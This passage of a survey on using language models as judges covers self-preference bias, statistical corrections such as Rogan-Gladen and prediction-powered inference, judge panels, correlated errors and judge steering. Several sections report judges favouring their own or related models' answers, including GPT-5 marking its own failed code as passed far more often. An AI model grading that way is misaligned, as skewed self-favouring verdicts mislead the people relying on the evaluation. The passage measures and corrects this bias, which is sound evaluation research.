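| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 0.32 |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. This figure is slightly inflated because each of the other judges also moved its own answer up, which pushed the remaining seven down. Correcting for this gives an average of about 1.07 places. The effect was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, when the judges ranked simulated conversations with patients.

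A judge's scores can hide a preference for its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, probably because it was strict with every answer, but it ranked them 2.22 places higher.

Nobody has yet checked these rankings against doctors' opinions, so the study shows that judges disagree about their own answers in a consistent direction, but not who is right. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used requirements that a program can check. On programming problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had. Its verdicts were 97 per cent accurate overall, so these false passes were rare. On a set of instructions such as "no commas", most judges also favoured their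 own answers, but the bias was statistically significant for only two.

Judges also favor answers from related models. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four open model families compared answers from all four, but no judge graded its own. The researchers measured the preference by comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers. It ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families and was 7.6 for both Qwen and Yi. A simpler measure, how much more support a judge gave its own family than the others, was 16.0 points for Qwen and −0.4 for Yi, but it also reflected answer quality, since Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

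### Self-preference or a hard question

Even when the right answer is known, a judge that chooses its own wrong answer may not be favoring itself. The question was probably hard for it, so it might have chosen a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They count as self-preference only how much more often the judge chooses its own wrong answer than the other model's. The table shows results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The middle column is calculated from the other two.

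| Judge | Chooses its own wrong answer | Chooses another model's wrong answer | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 53.9% | 51.1% | 2.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.9% | 39.8% | −5.9 |

Across 37,448 comparisons on nine datasets, only 10.4 per cent of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline. On MMLU, the excess rose steadily with size among the five Qwen models tested, although the largest ones got so few questions wrong that their figures are based on 50 to 70 items.

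Roytburg and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier, while all eight of Ansari's 2026 judges favoured their own answers. The models' age may not be the main difference, because the two studies also measure different things. If a judge overlooks an error because it made the same one, other judges will rank the answer lower than it does, and Ansari's method counts that gap as self-preference. Roytburg's method discounts the gap if the judge would have accepted the same error from another model. Ansari's measure matters more for a leaderboard, since the model gets an undeserved advantage whatever the cause.

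### Familiar text as a cause

The leading explanation is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token, and it assigns higher probabilities to text like its own. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave tokens from their own family about twice the probability, on average, that they gave tokens from other families. When the researchers added this predictability to their statistical model, the effect of family shrank by 61 per cent but remained significant. They present this result as a description, not as proof of a cause.

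If familiarity causes self-preference, hiding the authors' names should have little effect. Ansari and colleagues found this on 200 questions, where self-preference was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. However, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labels naming the author shifted the scores of identical text, which familiarity cannot explain.

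*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) tested the familiarity explanation more directly by rewriting the answers. Replacing some words with synonyms reduced self-preference. The researchers then had the judge paraphrase the rival answer, so that both answers were in its own style. If familiarity caused self-preference, this should have reduced it further, but it increased. The researchers' explanation is that once style no longer separates the answers, the judge favours the one it agrees with. A model usually agrees with its own answer, even when that answer is wrong.

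Not every study finds self-preference. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted human ratings of the same answers and found no significant preference in any of three model families. Zarei and colleagues found none overall in the one judge that also wrote summaries. In the study by Roytburg and colleagues, asking for step-by-step reasoning had inconsistent effects and made some Qwen judges worse. The simplest precaution is to have models from other families grade a model's answers.

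### Steering a judge's preferences

When neither answer is wrong, a preference for detail or brevity is a matter of taste, and an evaluator may want to change it. Cao and colleagues tested a way to do this in *JudgeProfile*. They asked 21 judges for an overall winner on about 50,000 pairs, and also which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and correctness. A regression then predicted the overall choice from the attributes:

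P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σ wₖdₖ))

Here dₖ is the judge's comparison on attribute k, wₖ is the weight of that attribute, and b is a constant. Even when two judges picked different winners, they agreed on 85.9 per cent of the attribute comparisons, counting only those where both judges' results stayed the same after the order of the answers was swapped. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to come from differences in the weights.

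To steer a judge, the researchers kept its attribute comparisons, fitted new weights for them to each dataset's reference labels, and let the weighted formula choose the winner. The table shows the formula's agreement with the labels on pairs not used in the fitting.

| Dataset | Judge's own choice | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 17 datasets | 66.5% | 72.0% |
| RM-Bench | 65.1% | 94.4% |
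| MT-Bench | 62.1% | 78.5% |
| PPE Best-of-K | 66.6% | 74.5% |
| RewardBench | 87.5% | 87.3% |
| JudgeBench | 73.2% | 70.9% |

The jump on RM-Bench is weak evidence of better judgement. The benchmark pairs a plain correct answer with an elaborate wrong one, and the longer answer was correct in only about 4 per cent of pairs, so always picking the shorter one would have scored about 96 per cent. Without RM-Bench, the average gain falls from 5.5 points to 4.0.

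On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively wrong, steering reduced the accuracy of nine of the ten judges that had started above 80 per cent. Kimi K3, for example, fell from 93.5 to 80.5 per cent. Several weak judges improved, including a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that rose from 50.6 to 66.9 per cent. One possible reason is that the formula adds up attributes, so enough clarity and detail can outweigh an error that a strong judge would treat as decisive.

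Too little training data may also have contributed, since the researchers fitted the 87 weights for JudgeBench to only 463 pairs. PPE Best-of-K also includes comparisons based on correctness, but it had 1,881 training pairs, and steering helped every judge on it, including Kimi K3. An evaluator who steers a judge towards a group's preferences should therefore also test the steered judge on pairs with a known right answer, and keep the judge's own verdict where the formula does worse.

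## Correcting and combining verdicts

An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can work back from the share of answers it passed to the true score.

### The correction formula

Let θ be the share of answers that are truly correct and p the share that the judge passes. The judge passes correct answers at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and passes incorrect answers at a rate of 1 minus its specificity:

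p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as judges.

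The judge in the fire-safety study had a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.968. Suppose it passes 55 per cent of a second model's answers:

θ = (0.55 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.518 / 0.818 ≈ 0.63

The second model's true score is about 63 per cent, so the raw score is 8 points too low. The direction of the error depends on the tested model as well as the judge. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 overstates the score of any model that is right less than 75 per cent of the time and understates the score of any model that is right more often. It therefore makes weak and strong models look closer together than they are. If the judge's error rates are the same for every model, the correction multiplies all the gaps between scores by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged.

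### Uncertainty in the error rates

An evaluator has to estimate the error rates from a limited number of human labels, which makes the corrected score less certain. Its 95 per cent margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

Here q₁ is the sensitivity, q₀ the specificity and n the number of answers that only the judge graded. People labelled another m₁ answers as correct and m₀ as incorrect.

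Suppose the judge graded 1,000 of the second model's answers, and people labelled 200 more, of which 127 were correct. The raw score of 55 per cent has a margin of ±3.1 points, which is misleadingly narrow because the score is 8 points off. The corrected score would have a margin of ±3.8 points if the judge's error rates were known exactly, but estimating them from 200 labels widens it to ±6.4. With those labels, even an unlimited number of verdicts from the judge would only reduce the margin to ±5.1. The margin also depends on the formula's denominator, which is 0.2 for a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, so the formula multiplies every sampling error by five.

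The 200 human labels alone would give the score with a margin of ±6.7 points, so the correction gains very little here. Lee, Zeng and colleagues work out when the correction does better than human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85, even with unlimited verdicts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough for the correction to help, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

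### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

The correction formula uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. If the labelled answers come from the model being tested, the human labels are also direct evidence of that model's score, and prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses this evidence. In an invented example, the judge passes 55 per cent of 1,000 unlabelled answers. On 200 labelled answers, the judge passes 53 per cent and people pass 61 per cent. PPI adds the 8-point difference to the 55 per cent, which gives 63 per cent.

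A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human score and gives the judge an adjustable weight, λ:

θ = human score + λ × (judge's score on unlabelled answers − judge's score on labelled answers)

When λ is 0, the estimate doesn't use the judge's verdicts, and when λ is 1, it is the ordinary PPI estimate. A poor judge gets a λ near 0, so it does little harm to the estimate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has a smaller variance than the correction formula when samples are large. The table applies the paper's variance formulas to the second model, with 200 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled answers.

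| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.7 points |
| Correction formula | ±6.4 points |
| PPI | ±5.4 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ (0.64) | ±4.6 points |

With PPI++, the 200 labels are about as useful as 420 labels would be without a judge. But PPI assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers being scored, so every new model needs new labels. Most versions also assume that the evaluator picks items without regard to earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings where the evaluator chooses the next pair of models based on the votes so far.

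### Error rates that differ between models

The correction formula's main practical advantage is that one set of labels can be reused for many models, but this works only if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. Suppose the second model gave even more of the extra detail that the fire-safety judge tended to fail. The judge's sensitivity on that model's answers might then be 0.75 instead of 0.85, and a raw score of 55 per cent would mean a true score of 72 per cent, the same as the first model's. The shared correction would still give 63 per cent, 9 points below the first model.

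Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case among the biology questions in MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two judges were much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | +4.8 |
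| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction made the error larger, and its confidence intervals clearly excluded the true value. Using separate error rates removed this false certainty, but with Mistral Large the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points, which is too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the sign of the gap right but estimated it at about three times its true size.

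Fiedler recommends calculating the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 for each tested model and comparing the results. With Mistral Large as the judge, the value was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, a clear warning against applying the same correction to both. A shared correction can still be wrong when the values are similar. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and their values did not differ significantly, but the shared correction put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind Qwen.

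One reason error rates differ is that judges share mistakes with the models they grade. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. The researchers then used some models' answers in place of the answer key. Each of these judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those related to it, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. The researchers recommend measuring error rates separately for each pair of judge and tested model.

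### Finding rare failures

Correction works badly when the evaluator is looking for something rare. Suppose one chatbot reply in 1,000 is harmful, and a judge flags every harmful reply along with 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Of 100,000 replies, it flags 100 harmful and 999 harmless ones, so only 9 per cent of its flags are right. The formula could still recover the overall rate of harm, but only if the evaluator knew the false alarm rate very precisely. An evaluator who estimated it at 1.2 per cent instead of 1 per cent would calculate a negative rate of harm.

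Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describe this problem at MagicSchool, a company whose AI products serve teachers and pupils. Its 21 judges each look for one fault, such as a false claim or excessive praise, and analysts review the flags. On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the judges raised 4,002 flags, of which only 24 (0.6 per cent) were right. The team made three changes:

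- **Unanimous runs:** for most faults, the same judge grades a response up to five times, and the system raises a flag only if every run fails it. The first pass ends the process, which keeps the cost low.
- **Choice of model:** the team picked the best judge model for each fault.
- **Softer rubrics:** many rubrics now require a fault to be unambiguous or to dominate the response. The old rubric for excessive praise could fail a response for containing three encouraging phrases.

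The new system raised 88 flags, of which 43 (49 per cent) were right. A judge that never flagged anything would raise no false alarms, so the team also wrote 570 responses with severe faults. All 21 judges caught every severe case meant for them, though one of them had previously caught only 73 per cent. These cases are weak evidence about moderate faults, which a unanimous rule is more likely to miss.

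The two precision figures are not quite comparable, because the team checked the old flags with both fixed rules and human reviewers, but the new ones with human reviewers only. Even if the old flags had included all 43 of the later finds as well as the original 24, their precision would have been below 2 per cent. The team also tuned the judges on the same cases it used to measure them, so the improvement may be smaller on new material.

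The study cannot separate the effects of the three changes, but repeated runs were not always necessary. The judge that checks reading level went from flagging 11.3 per cent of cases to none using a different model, a softer rubric and only a single run.

### What repeated runs can fix

Repeating a judgement helps with errors that vary from run to run. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on the same answers, with the model version fixed and the randomness setting at zero. On Arena-Hard, about 5 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts still flipped, compared with 0.13 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 to 10 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

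These changes largely cancel out in a total. Gemini's ten runs always put the same models at the top, although adjacent models in the middle of the ranking sometimes swapped places. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that, for one pair of close models, 21.2 per cent of the individual outcomes changed on a rerun, but the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. Repeated runs are therefore most useful when someone acts on individual verdicts, as MagicSchool's analysts do.

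In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, changing the judge moved the score by up to four points, more than rerunning the same judge did. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models in which one was expected to beat the other, based on their makers' product tiers and public rankings. The expected winner won in every Gemini run in 12 pairs, but won with every judge in only 8. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs and more than one judge.

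Extra runs do not remove an error that the judge makes every time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama 3 8B repeated its exact scores for 97.3 per cent of responses and Qwen 2.5 7B for 92.3 per cent, but Llama agreed less with people.

### Replacing the judge

Evaluators sometimes have to change judges because a company retires or updates a model. At MagicSchool, an update to one judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97 to 11 per cent in a day, although the product had not become less accurate. An evaluator can avoid this confusion by running the new judge on answers people have already labelled, which gives its error rates without new human labelling, and then using it to regrade the older models.

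A newer judge is not always better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases on four datasets. Moving from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to the 4-billion version raised accuracy from 46.3 to 61.7 per cent on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs. The same upgrade made a statistically reliable difference on Chatbot Arena votes, but no other single upgrade did so on any dataset. No judge was best on all four datasets.

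More accurate judges were less biased, but some bias remained. On LLMBar, the smallest Qwen model changed 32 per cent of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, and the MiniMax models changed 11.7 to 14.7 per cent. The newest MiniMax model changed 14.7 per cent, so an upgrade can leave position bias unchanged or make it slightly worse.

### Panels of judges

In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed replacing a single large judge with a panel of smaller models from different companies. The three models in their panel, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, graded each answer separately and then voted. The table shows agreement with human graders (Cohen's kappa) on three sets of questions with reference answers.

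| Dataset | GPT-4 alone | Best panel member alone | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.873 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets and cost about an eighth as much. But on each dataset, one small model alone did almost as well as the panel or slightly better. GPT-4's low score on Natural Questions was partly due to the prompt, since telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa to 0.725. The stronger argument for the panel is that its errors varied less across the tested models. On harder questions, the gap between its scores and people's had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. Averaging three judges also reduced bias in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study.

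### Why shared errors limit voting

Voting works well when judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and err independently, the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. If they all err on the same items, it is right only 80 per cent of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures where real panels fall between these extremes. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth this many independent votes:

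effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine judges from seven companies had an average correlation of 0.391 on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. That makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 2.6. The table shows the panel's accuracy on four datasets.

| Dataset | Best single judge | Panel of nine | Panel if errors were independent |
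|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

Even when all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped, because the average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy added at most 0.2 points.

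Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people rejected, because people disagreed on many items in the first three datasets. But on the MNLI items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes. The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, since an evaluator needs human labels to identify that judge. Without labels, using a panel at least avoids relying on a single bad judge.

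Repeated votes from one model help even less. Yang and colleagues found that the errors of repeated Qwen3 runs had a correlation of at least 0.94 on LLMBar, so five votes were barely more useful than one. The smallest Qwen model's accuracy rose from 46.3 per cent with one vote to 47.5 with three and 48.2 with five. Using a different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that decision models and ordinary language models tend to make the same errors, and that passing items from one to the other gained little.

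Panels did better in *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025), where judges compared short answers with references. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B graded each answer, and GPT-3.5 cast a deciding vote only if they disagreed. This gives the same result as a majority vote of all three but takes fewer calls, because a third vote cannot overturn two that agree. On Llama's answers to Natural Questions, kappa with the human majority was 0.927 for the panel and 0.833 for its best member. When judges have a reference, many of their errors may be slips in comparing two texts, which different models make on different items. Kohli's judges had to rely on their own understanding of the sentences, and models with similar training are more likely to make the same mistakes in that task.

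### Debate between judges

Judges can also read each other's arguments before giving a final verdict. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate LLMBar items for up to three rounds. Pairing the smallest Qwen with GLM-5.1, a much stronger model, raised accuracy by 31.7 points between the first round and the final verdict, while pairs of similar strength gained 0.5 to 5 points. But the best result reported for a mixed pair, 89.7 per cent for Qwen3-4B with GLM-5.1, was no better than the 90.0 per cent that GLM-5.1 scored alone.

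Part of the gain may also come from the software, which recorded any unreadable verdict in the first round as a vote for answer A. A judge that only corrected its format later would therefore appear to have improved its verdict. The researchers did not save the original replies, so they cannot tell how often this happened.

### Whether a judge can stand in for a person

An evaluator can't tell from a kappa of 0.7 whether a judge is good enough to replace a human annotator, because human annotators also disagree with each other. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, instead compare the judge with individual people. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test sets aside one person at a time and checks whether the judge's labels or that person's are closer to the others' labels. It also makes some allowance for the judge's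 lower cost.

The comparison produces an average advantage probability, the chance that the judge's label is at least as good as that of a randomly chosen annotator. Calderon and colleagues tried six models with four types of prompt on ten datasets, and at least one combination passed on nine of the datasets. With up to 24 combinations per dataset, some may have passed by luck, so an evaluator should choose the judge and prompt before running the test.

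A judge that passes can still distort a benchmark, so its scores may need correcting. If it scores long answers slightly too high, it may match people as well as any one annotator does, but it will make the same error on every item. A team of annotators would have different biases, which would partly cancel out.

### Correcting individual scores

The correction formula and PPI adjust a total without showing which verdicts are wrong. *PRISM* (Yamamoto and Kuroki, 2026) corrects each score separately by changing the judge's instructions but not the graded text. In one example, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a one-line news summary 6 out of 10. The score fell to 5 when the judge was told to give more weight to how much of the article the summary covered, and rose to 7 when it was told to give that less weight.

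These changes show how strongly each score depends on coverage. PRISM repeats the test for other attributes, such as length and formality, and fits a regression to human ratings to learn which changes predict the judge's errors:

corrected score = original score − Σ βₖΔₖ

Each Δₖ is the change that one instruction causes, measured from less emphasis to more, and βₖ is the learned weight of that change. In the example, both coverage changes are −1 (from 6 to 5 and from 7 to 6). With weights of 0.3 and 0.2, the corrected score would be 6.5. The table shows the rank correlation with human ratings on news summaries (SummEval) and short stories (HANNA). Jev is a decision model.

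| Method | Summaries, Jev | Summaries, Sol | Stories, Jev | Stories, Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.654 | 0.693 | 0.459 | 0.462 |
| PRISM | 0.705 | 0.706 | 0.599 | 0.546 |
| G-Eval | 0.701 | 0.721 | 0.528 | 0.587 |
| Detailed rubric scores, fitted to human ratings | 0.745 | 0.707 | 0.549 | 0.528 |

PRISM improved on the original scores in all four cases, but it was the best method only for stories graded by Jev. With Sol as the grader, G-Eval did better than PRISM on both tasks, and it needs no human ratings. PRISM needs two extra calls for each attribute, and for the summaries it learned from expert ratings of about 1,280 texts, so it is most suitable for an evaluator who already has many ratings but no agreed rubric.
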